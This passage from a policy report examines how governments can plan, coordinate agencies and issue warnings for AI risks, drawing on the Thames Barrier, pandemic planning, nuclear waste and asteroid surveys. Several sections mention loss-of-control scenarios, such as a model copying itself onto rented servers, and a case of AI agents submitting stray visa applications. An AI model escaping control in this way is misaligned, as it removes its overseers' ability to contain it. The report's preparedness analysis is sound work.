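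The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, is one such plan. It covers flood defences from west London to the sea until the end of the century. It begins with maintaining and improving existing walls. Later the government will have to choose between upgrading the Thames Barrier and building a new one, possibly further downriver. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. It reviews the plan every five years, with a fuller review every ten.

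The first full review led to a revised plan in 2023, which moved the deadline for raising defences upriver of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The government is due to choose the long-term option by 2040 so that it can be in place by 2070. The earlier deadline for raising defences is decent evidence that regular reviews can make a government act sooner, although most of the spending and the hardest choice are still to come.

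The Barrier's closures also show why one indicator is not enough. The Barrier closed 50 times in the exceptionally wet winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier winter, and hardly at all in the next. Anyone extrapolating from that winter would have started building a new barrier decades too soon.

An AI pathway might begin with voluntary tests of models before release. These work as long as every frontier developer agrees to them. The signpost would therefore be the share of frontier models the government has tested, and the first refusal would be the trigger for compulsory testing. A new law may take years, so Parliament would have to pass it before any refusal and let a minister bring it into force. Compulsory testing would stop being enough once anyone could download an equally dangerous model, and the government would then have to switch its effort to defending likely targets.

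The Thames is easier to plan for than AI because its planners have long tide records and the sea rises by millimetres a year. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would double 15 times in the five years between Thames reviews, growing more than 30,000-fold. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviewing AI rules every three or six months, but at that rate time horizons would still grow 2.8-fold in six months. His framework is also meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but nobody has tested it. AI signposts can also stop working. A test is no longer a useful measure once models solve nearly all of it, whereas a tide gauge still works when the water is high. An AI pathway therefore needs replacement signposts as well as replacement actions.

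### Listing what a government must be able to do

Pathways help planners time their actions, but someone has to list the actions first. Military planners have long used *capability-based planning*: they ask what their forces must be able to do across many possible wars, rather than building them for one expected enemy. Mengesha and colleagues apply this to AI crises. They point out that planners can ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented servers, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency shut the servers down, without knowing how likely such an event is.

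The paper presents 28 scenarios (one of its charts shows 29) in which AI contributes to a biological attack, a cyberattack, a seizure of power, or a loss of human control. To keep the scenarios varied, the team chose three yes-or-no questions for each of these four classes. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. When several fitted, it chose the most severe, which skews the collection towards disasters.

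They then listed 65 response capabilities, each of which is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. Crossing these with the scenarios makes 1,820 cells. A rater first answers three questions about each cell:

- Is the response capability *applicable*, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it *deployable*, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation?
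- Is it *necessary*, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it?

Raters then score each action on two three-point scales, one for how much it would help and one for the harm it would do to others. A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. Suppose raters judge that cutting off a data centre would be decisive against an escaped model, would do moderate harm to innocent customers, and has no substitute. It would qualify under a "no-regret" rule, which accepts useful actions unless they do severe harm, and under a rule for actions that have no substitute. A "do-no-harm" rule would exclude it, because that rule allows only the expense and practical burden of the action itself.

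So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. Twelve of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible because governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence centres, while nobody has much practice at containing an AI system.

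Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them might in effect have none. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28% of the time. But Mengesha and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the "necessary" ratings, which a small team assigned by imagining crises that have never happened. Real emergency services often manage with improvised substitutes.

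In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every decision rule. This would be the most useful result for a minister, because a government could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement between the rules is built in, because four of the five require an action to be at least partly effective. The fifth counts only decisive actions, and coordination, though helpful in nearly every scenario, seldom stops a crisis by itself. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in about nine.

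Mengesha and colleagues also checked their scenarios against the Government Office for Science's five futures and found that every scenario could happen in at least two of them. They argue that the government therefore can't dismiss the scenarios as outside its own range of uncertainty. That is fair, but only about 14% of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, the future in which AI progress slows. In that future, a government that had prepared for every scenario would have prepared mostly for things that can't happen yet.

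They acknowledge other limits. Having two people rate every cell would take 3,640 sets of judgements, and language models could help only after researchers had checked them against human experts. The matrix ranks actions but doesn't divide a budget between them. It covers what a crisis would demand but not what any particular government already has. It also sets no triggers, so it has to be combined with something like a pathway. The scenarios carry no explicit weights, but the number of each kind still affects the ranking. If a team doubled the number of cyber scenarios, cyber defences would move up the list.

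### The American and British lists

The United States has already made the mistake of planning around a fixed set of scenarios. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, which set out what federal, state and local bodies should be able to do in an emergency. Officials derived the list from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The scenarios dated from the years after the September 2001 attacks, and Mengesha and colleagues note that they continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

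Britain's National Capabilities Assessment checks 23 response capabilities against the consequences of the reasonable worst-case scenarios. Unlike the American list, which tells agencies what to build, it can reveal what they haven't built. In 2026, officials set up a dedicated team to challenge the results for the first time. Local emergency planners have gone through similar assessments since a pilot in September 2024, on subjects such as cyberattacks, telecoms and water supply. The national assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how well the government did.

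The assessment also depends on which scenarios officials include. Because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, the public register has no worst-case scenario for a loss of control. Unless the classified version has one, the assessment can test whether Britain would cope with a blackout caused by an AI system, but not whether anyone could stop the system from causing another. Adding a few AI scenarios to the existing assessment would cost much less than creating a new one.

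### Preparing for everything, or for nothing yet

Critics can object that an imaginative planner can always think of another disaster, and that without an estimate of its likelihood, nobody can argue against funding preparations for it. Mengesha and colleagues themselves expect that preparing for a broad set of scenarios would cost far more than a government can afford.

Part of the reply is that the regret table counts wasted money as a loss. The full plan does best if AI takes off, but it costs £11 billion more than necessary if progress slows, so planners using this method would reject it. Planners can also prepare for consequences that many disasters share. Backup generators help a hospital after a storm, a cyberattack or an AI accident, so the government can buy them without deciding which is most likely. The list of measures needed only for AI may then be short. In the pilot, the only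 actions needed for existential scenarios but not for global catastrophes were ways of containing AI models, their deployment, the compute they run on and the surrounding infrastructure.

Governments still need some probabilities to choose between plans. If a health minister and a science minister compete for the same £100 million, showing that each plan is useful in many futures doesn't settle who should get it. Rough ranges may be enough, as in the example where the choice depended only on whether the chance of take-off was above or below 7.6%. But if the government refused to discuss likelihood at all, the money would go to whichever minister wrote more scenarios.

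The opposite complaint is that adaptive plans give politicians a respectable excuse for delay. This can happen if a review is late or a minister ignores its result. Defenders reply that a proper pathway specifies the decision, the evidence it depends on and the latest date for making it. They can also point to the Thames, where the first full review made a deadline 15 years earlier.

Postponing a decision is also safe only while the later options remain open, and keeping them open costs money now. The Thames planners ask local authorities to reserve land for defences that London may not need for decades, because the land would be hard to clear once it had houses on it. For AI, governments would similarly have to secure legal powers over data centres and train people to use them before a crisis. Some options can't be kept open. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can retrieve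 every copy, so a government that wants to influence that decision has to take part before the release.

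## Dividing the work between agencies

No single agency can watch every signpost in such a plan. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export officials see chip shipments, and the Energy Department's statisticians ask data centres about their power use. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Intelligence services follow foreign developers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows jobs. This split makes sense because each agency has people who know the subject and the legal authority to ask questions about it.

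But some problems are visible only to someone who holds two sets of records. Suppose an American cloud company ships 40,000 H100s to its site in Malaysia. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips need around 55 megawatts. The site's meter shows that it draws only 20 megawatts, enough for about 14,500 chips. The export official's records show a lawful shipment, and the energy official's show an ordinary data centre. Only someone with both would ask about the other 25,500 chips, which could be idle, still in their boxes or in China.

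### Four ways to organise the work

The simplest arrangement is a lead department, one ministry that is responsible for the whole risk. It already has staff, a budget and a minister whom Parliament can question. But it tends to focus on the part of the problem it already works on. A science ministry will probably think about research and industry before power stations, and it may be promoting the same companies it is supposed to monitor. Other ministries can also turn down its requests, because its minister doesn't outrank theirs.

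A coordinating council brings together the heads of several agencies, while each agency keeps its own data and legal powers. A president can create one quickly. Councils can divide work among agencies, but they are poor at analysis because their members have agencies to run and the council seldom has its own analysts. If every member can block a decision, the council will settle on whatever its most reluctant member accepts.

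A joint data centre employs analysts to combine the agencies' records, so it is the arrangement most likely to detect the missing chips. It also depends most on the agencies' goodwill, since it can't analyse data they don't share.

A unit in the White House or the Cabinet Office can settle a dispute between two ministries quickly, because its staff speak for the president or prime minister. But these units are usually small, and their staff are diverted to whatever crisis is in the news. Staff who work that close to a politician may also find it hard to publish an embarrassing number.

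Most governments use a mixture. The November chip rule, for example, was the joint work of a White House council and two departments.

### The biosurveillance centre

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center is the closest tested example of a joint data centre. Congress created it within the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to detect outbreaks and biological attacks early by combining data on human, animal and plant health, food and the environment.

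The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined the centre repeatedly. In 2009 it found that only two of 11 partner agencies had assigned staff to the centre. The centre's computer system mostly collected public material from the internet, because the agencies had not supplied anything better. The agencies mainly feared that the centre would release their data before they did, or use it in analysis that contradicted their own, according to *biosurveillance stays stovepiped* (2010) from ASIS, an association of security professionals. Some agencies said that in a major crisis they would send critical data to Homeland Security's main operations centre instead.

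The centre published a strategy in 2012 to gain its partners' support, but it had little success. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that, of 19 federal partners surveyed, five shared raw data and three had sent a liaison officer. The law required member agencies to connect their data systems to the centre's, but only under protocols that both sides agreed on, and it required only their "best efforts" to integrate information.

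Some of the partners' reasons were about trust. One worried that sharing data too widely could hurt farm exports. Another said that people hesitated to share with Homeland Security because the department also enforces the law and might pass the data on without context. Other reasons were legal. The Food and Drug Administration could not hand over companies' confidential information. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received much of its data from states under agreements that restricted further sharing. It could release some of the data after removing details that identified patients, but by then the information was too old to act on.

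Without raw data, the centre's analysts mostly repeated what the agencies had already published. Eight of the 11 partners with a major role in biosurveillance therefore said the centre gave them little or no help in identifying biological events, and they had no strong reason to send it the data or people it needed. Partners with smaller roles had a higher opinion of it because they lacked the time to read everything themselves.

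The centre could call analysts from all the agencies to an emergency teleconference, but the White House also had its own procedure for senior officials. Five of the 19 partners were unclear about the difference, although the auditors had not asked specifically about it.

After 2015 the centre concentrated on data it could lawfully get. Since 2017 authorised analysts have been able to use Veterans Affairs medical data with patients' identities removed, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2023). The centre also helped improve an Interior Department database of wildlife deaths, obtained flight and cargo data from the customs service, and bought access to ambulance records from a private supplier. It pays part of the cost of its liaison officers, who still come from the same three departments as in 2015. The centre still cannot get the CDC's raw data, because the CDC considers it impractical to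 renegotiate its agreements with every state and local government.

By 2023, officials at 11 of the 12 agencies that GAO interviewed used the centre's reports, and several said the reports had been particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These interviews aren't comparable with the 2015 survey, because GAO chose the agencies partly for their familiarity with the centre's work. The centre's plans also lacked clear performance measures, so it is hard to say how much the centre had improved.

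Giving the centre a legal right to the data might not have been enough. GAO considered that option in 2015 and warned that integrating data was an unproven way to detect biological threats. A new disease has no known pattern for analysts to look for, and one partner pointed out that nobody had ever detected a large-scale threat this way.

AI should be easier in this respect, at least for compute, because comparing chips with electricity takes one division and the analyst knows roughly what the answer should be. But the obstacles to sharing data are just as bad. American law restricts what the Bureau of Labor Statistics can do with answers it collected for statistical purposes, testers have agreements with developers, and intelligence services protect their sources. A joint centre for AI would therefore do better to start with two or three datasets it can lawfully combine than with a plan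 to connect everything.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It is a White House coordinating council that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the council. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that a charter seen by reporters lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

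The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October 2026, which gave it 120 days to produce a report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027 and is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

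Incident reporting is the most concrete part of the plan. Michael is to build a system that AI companies would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to report and of automated alerts, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a Deutsche Welle story. Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce.

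The force's first case is a decent argument for a central body. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. The State Department runs the website but does not supervise AI developers. Without a central contact, every agency that found a stray AI agent in its systems would have to work out whose it was and whom to call. Clayton says that the government told Anthropic immediately to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

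Critics doubt that the force can do much more than make such calls. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the White House has disclosed neither its powers nor a budget. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Several influential Republican senators learned of the plan only when Trump announced it, according to Politico, as cited by UA.News.

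The biosurveillance centre had a statute and at least $10 million a year, but GAO doubted that an office of its rank could influence other departments' decisions. The force has the opposite problem. It ranks high enough that it can probably get a cabinet secretary to send data once, but a monthly series needs permanent analysts and a law that lets them keep the records.

Its membership doesn't match that job well. None of the members named in press reports comes from Commerce, Energy or Labor, which hold the chip, electricity and employment data, although the published lists may be incomplete. Its leadership could also make companies less candid. Some agencies hesitated to share data with Homeland Security because of its law enforcement role. An AI company reporting a break-in to the force would be telling the country's intelligence chief and the head of a consumer protection agency that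 can sue it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI. A law creating a reporting duty would need to specify which of these bodies may use the reports.

On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The attorney general said it will work in partnership with Clayton (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). This prosecutor's unit has a different job from the policy council but nearly the same name, so a company that discovers foreign hackers in its systems could reasonably contact either. Biosurveillance officials had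 the same trouble with their two emergency procedures.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies mainly on a lead department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It makes AI policy, keeps the AI risk register and contains AISI, which tests the models. The Government Office for Science writes the scenarios. The Cabinet Office runs the National Risk Register, checks whether the country could cope with the disasters it lists, and brings departments together in an emergency.

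Together these bodies cover most of the work, but Mengesha and colleagues found that none is responsible for working out what response capabilities AI would require. AISI can report that a model can copy itself onto other computers, and the Government Office for Science can describe a future in which models do so, but neither is responsible for asking who would shut those computers down. The Cabinet Office asks such questions about other disasters, but the public register contains no loss-of-control scenario for it to start from. The obvious solution is to give the Cabinet Office this task and require AISI to supply the technical part.

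Departments also need to agree on which risks they are worried about. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) noted that the British government's AI white paper stressed avoiding burdens on investment, while the government's most senior members spoke abroad about AI safety. They blamed this mismatch on the lack of a shared way to classify the risks. They also wanted the government to measure job displacement, the global pace of AI innovation and public perceptions of AI, which no single department covers.

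The EU divides the work by law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, such as hiring software, once the rules for those systems apply. A board of member states' representatives helps the authorities apply the law consistently. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office then decides whether to investigate.

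Under the AI Act, a national authority can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model the system is built on. The AI Office must send the relevant information within 30 days. This deadline is firmer than a "best efforts" commitment, but the AI Office decides what is relevant, and a small country's regulator needs staff who can understand the information.

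### What governments tell each other

US export officials can't directly check how much power a data centre in Malaysia uses. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would create a record of both, but the two governments would still need an agreement to compare their records.

Members of the main network for government testers exchange a different kind of information, mostly testing methods and the results of joint exercises. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B to learn how to make their results comparable. Anyone could download that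 model, so no developer had to grant access.

Sharing results on unreleased models is harder because it requires the developer's cooperation. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. A joint test can expose errors that one team would miss, but two tests a year are too few to show a trend.

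The US-China channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced in September 2026, could help one side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It is designed to report single events, so neither government should expect to learn the other's test scores or chip counts from it. Even an incident report could contain very little information. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents lists what a country must report, including the accident's time, exact location and nature. A similar list for AI might include which model was involved, whose computers it had reached and whether it was still running. Both governments would have reason to withhold some of this, because it would reveal how capable their unreleased models were.

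### One warning, six handovers

Suppose that in March 2027 a tester at AISI finds that an unreleased American model can break into the kind of control system that British electricity companies use. The warning has to get through six handovers before ministers order those companies to strengthen their defences.

1. The tester tells AISI's managers. They will want to rerun the test in case the task was faulty, and a cautious manager can always ask for one more run.
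2. AISI tells the developer, which may dispute the result or promise a fix before release. If the access agreement limits what AISI may pass on, the warning could stop here.
3. AISI briefs the science secretary and the National Cyber Security Centre. If the summary is full of caveats, the minister may conclude that nothing needs doing yet.
4. The science department tells the energy department, which is responsible for electricity but may have nobody who can judge an AI test. Secrecy may also keep the details from the engineers who would do the repairs.
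5. The Cabinet Office settles who pays and who acts. Without a plan for this kind of attack, the departments have to invent one, and any of them can ask for more evidence.
6. The energy secretary issues the order. The Electricity Act 1989 allows ministers to direct companies to protect their installations, after consulting them. The companies may reply that they lack the staff or equipment to comply in time.

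The order would also apply only to the electricity companies. Britain has no frontier AI law that lets a minister make the developer delay the release.

If each handover takes two weeks, the order arrives after twelve weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60% over those twelve weeks, so the companies would be preparing for a weaker model than the one they are likely to face. The upgrades begin only after this delay, so a lead time that counts only the engineering work will be too short.

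Officials can remove steps from the warning process before a warning is needed. AISI's agreements with developers could list the findings that go to ministers the same day, and the energy department could give a few engineers at each company security clearance in advance. A rehearsal with an invented test result would show where warnings get held up, and would take everyone involved about a day.

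## Why earlier long-term risk programmes were late or failed

In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which exposed serious weaknesses. Important fixes were still unfinished when a real pandemic arrived just over three years later. Official reviews have examined that failure and two slower American ones, in nuclear waste disposal and the search for dangerous asteroids.

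### British pandemic planning

Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy dealt with influenza. This was a reasonable first guess, since influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But planners assumed that any other new disease would be far milder. The 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and up to 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. The health department believed such a disease would stay within health settings, according to a summary of evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had spread largely in hospitals, but Covid-19 spread far beyond them.

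The influenza assumption determined what officials prepared. Emma Reed, a senior official in the department, told the Inquiry that she knew of no conversations about planning for self-isolation, closed borders or mass quarantine. Ministers therefore had to improvise a national lockdown in March 2020, and nobody had assessed its side effects. Two years later, according to the Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), a government board called this a significant gap and noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

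Some officials had seen part of the problem before doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of Covid-19 cases in December 2019. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the national risk assessment. He warned that its method did not adequately capture how one risk can set off or worsen another. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring.

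The final report of the Cygnus exercise was much blunter, finding British preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports that the government withheld the lessons from local councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response. A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists 22 detailed lessons and matches each to later work. It dates from June 2020, three months into the national lockdown. Reed told the Inquiry that officials had not prioritised important parts of the follow-up work. In 2018 and 2019 the government had moved many emergency planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

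No law set a deadline for any of this, so there was no missed deadline to alert Parliament. Outsiders also thought Britain was well prepared. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, ranked it second in the world. An index that scores plans and institutions can easily rank a country highly even when its plan is for the wrong disease. Hallett concluded that the country was in fact ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Its public services were running close to or beyond capacity, and its population had high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity.

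Hallett also found the responsible institutions too complex, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn (2024). She made ten recommendations, including a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). By June 2025, the government had closed the recommendation on publishing regular preparedness reports, but not yet those on holding regular exercises and publishing their lessons (UK Government, 2025). Those open recommendations most closely address what went wrong after Cygnus.

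### American nuclear waste

Congress gave the nuclear waste programme a legal deadline and a dedicated source of money, both of which British pandemic planning lacked. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from commercial reactors. Reactor owners signed contracts with the Energy Department and paid fees into a fund. In return, the department promised to start disposing of their fuel by 31 January 1998, as Exchange Monitor recounts, but it still has no repository.

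The US nuclear waste programme had plenty of money. According to *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the government has collected over $65 billion including interest and spent $11.5 billion of it, leaving more than $50 billion in the fund. But the Department of Energy can't spend any of that without Congress's approval, and it stopped collecting fees in 2014 under a court order.

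The programme failed because of a dispute over the site. In 1987 Congress told the department to stop comparing locations and study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state objected from the start. In 2002 its governor vetoed the choice under the 1982 Act, and Congress overrode him. Nevada kept fighting in court and in the Senate, where its senator Harry Reid later became majority leader. When the Obama administration gave up on the site and licensing stopped in 2010, according to HSToday, nobody had prepared a second one.

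Even if Yucca Mountain had opened, it would not have held all the waste. Cawley (2009) told Congress that the law limited the repository to 70,000 metric tons and that existing civilian and military waste might already exceed this. By February 2026, reactor sites held nearly 100,000 tons of spent commercial fuel alone, and the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University expects another 40,000 before the current reactors' licences end.

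Reactor owners sued over the missed deadline. GAO reports that the government had paid them $4.5 billion in damages by 2014 and $8.6 billion by 2020, an average of about $1.9 million a day between those years. C3 News Magazine's *America’s Nuclear Renaissance Deserves a Fuel Policy to Match* puts the total at more than $10.6 billion. The magazine campaigns for nuclear power, but its figure fits the earlier trend. The payments will keep growing. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024) reports that the Energy Department estimated its overall liability in 2024 at between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion.

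Even a penalty of this size has not forced a decision, probably because the damages come from a general government account and not from the Energy Department's budget. Instead, the department reduced its liability for reactors planned in the 2000s by writing contracts that delay the date for collecting fuel and limit what it owes if it fails to collect it.

GAO's *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management* (2014) describes a new plan, announced by the US Department of Energy in 2013, to open interim storage sites for spent fuel in 2021 and 2025. The fuel is still at the reactors. GAO later advised Congress to authorise a new search for a site based on local consent, and recorded in February 2025 that Congress had not acted. The fuel is in pools and steel casks that the Heritage Foundation considers safe, so the failure has so far cost money but caused no deaths.

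### The asteroid survey

In the 1990s Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA reached that target around 2010, a couple of years late. Congress had already set a harder goal in 2005, to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. An object that size could devastate a region, and there are thought to be about 25,000 of them, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

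The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found 24% of the near-Earth objects it was looking for by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in about 2048. NASA estimated that it would take at least 30 years without a new telescope, which is plausible because the easiest objects to spot are usually found first.

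Many of the missing asteroids are dark or hidden in the Sun's glare. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects their heat, should complete the survey within 10 to 12 years of launch. But the first concept study that led to it dates from 2016, eleven years after the law. Even if the telescope launches in September 2027 as planned, the survey will probably finish 17 to 19 years late.

The 2005 law set a target without providing money for a telescope. In later years NASA repeatedly gave the project less than it needed. For 2023, for example, NASA had projected that the project would need $174.2 million, but it received $90 million. A new plan in 2022 moved the committed launch date from 2026 to June 2028 and raised the estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The inspector general blames funding constraints, although early estimates for spacecraft often prove too low. In 2026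 GAO found that the project was within its revised budget and schedule but short of reserves. It also found faults in the detector system and a test chamber that was not ready on time.

The survey also lacked staff. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* describes a 2014 review, which found that the budget had grown tenfold in five years while one executive ran the programme without an overall plan or dedicated staff. NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but in May 2025 a single full-time civil servant still ran it, with help from a contractor and part-time staff. Two internal reviews in 2023 had identified this problem, but neither led to changes. Part of the difficulty is that the office sits in a science division that prefers missions of discovery, so cataloguing asteroids as a public service has to compete with Mars missions for money.

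But the office has a working trigger for warnings. If an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth, NASA has to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. In January 2025 the estimate for an asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed 1%, and NASA sent the warnings. By late February better measurements had reduced the chance to almost zero. Officials had agreed in advance what to do with an uncertain number, and the false alarm did no obvious harm. But the trigger can't help with objects that astronomers haven't found. In 2019 they discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit.

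### Two programmes that did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about the end of the century. Scientists soon concluded that this cut was far too small. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

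The parties could move this fast because the treaty provides for regular updates to its rules. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then make an *adjustment*, which tightens the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without further approval from national parliaments. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A separate fund pays developing countries' costs.

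The treaty also benefits from measurements that don't depend on what countries report. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

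The nuclear-test monitoring network has succeeded in a narrower sense. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it lacks ratification from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia. But the signatories set up a preparatory commission that year, with its own staff and contributions from member states, to have the monitoring system ready when the treaty takes effect.

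The commission has certified about 90% of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The network monitors vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection to follow up a detection until the treaty is in force. The technical work went ahead because it didn't have to wait for agreement on the ban.

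### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on 3,141 American counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They compared both totals with the vote for the president's party, and also had figures for disaster damage.

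Counties differ in countless ways, so the analysis compares each county with itself over time. It also removes the national swing in each election and allows for disaster damage and the party's previous result. In the fuller version of the model, the estimated effect on the vote, in percentage points, is:

0.454 × ln(relief per person + 1) − 0.136 × ln(preparedness per person + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and spending is in dollars. If relief spending rises from $1 to $10 a person, the logarithm rises by 1.70 and the president's party gains 0.77 points. With the same increase in preparedness spending, the party loses 0.23 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.58 to a gain of 0.12, so the true effect may well be zero. A gain as large as the one from relief spending is very unlikely.

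Preparedness spending was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1% over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 per dollar spent. Because a flood wall keeps working for years, they estimated a total of about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and wear. The standard error on the 0.105% gives a range of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar for the next cycle alone. These estimates are also averages, and the next dollar would have prevented less damage if the government had already chosen its best projects.

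The federal government actually spent far more on relief than on preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Healy and Malhotra separated relief payments to individuals from relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments to individuals won votes. This makes the study's main finding less damning for voters, who may be rewarding money they receive personally rather than punishing governments for preparing. Impatience is probably not the explanation, because preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others. A government that measures AI will have the same difficulty winning votes for its work, because it produces statistics and warnings for everyone and makes no payments to individuals.

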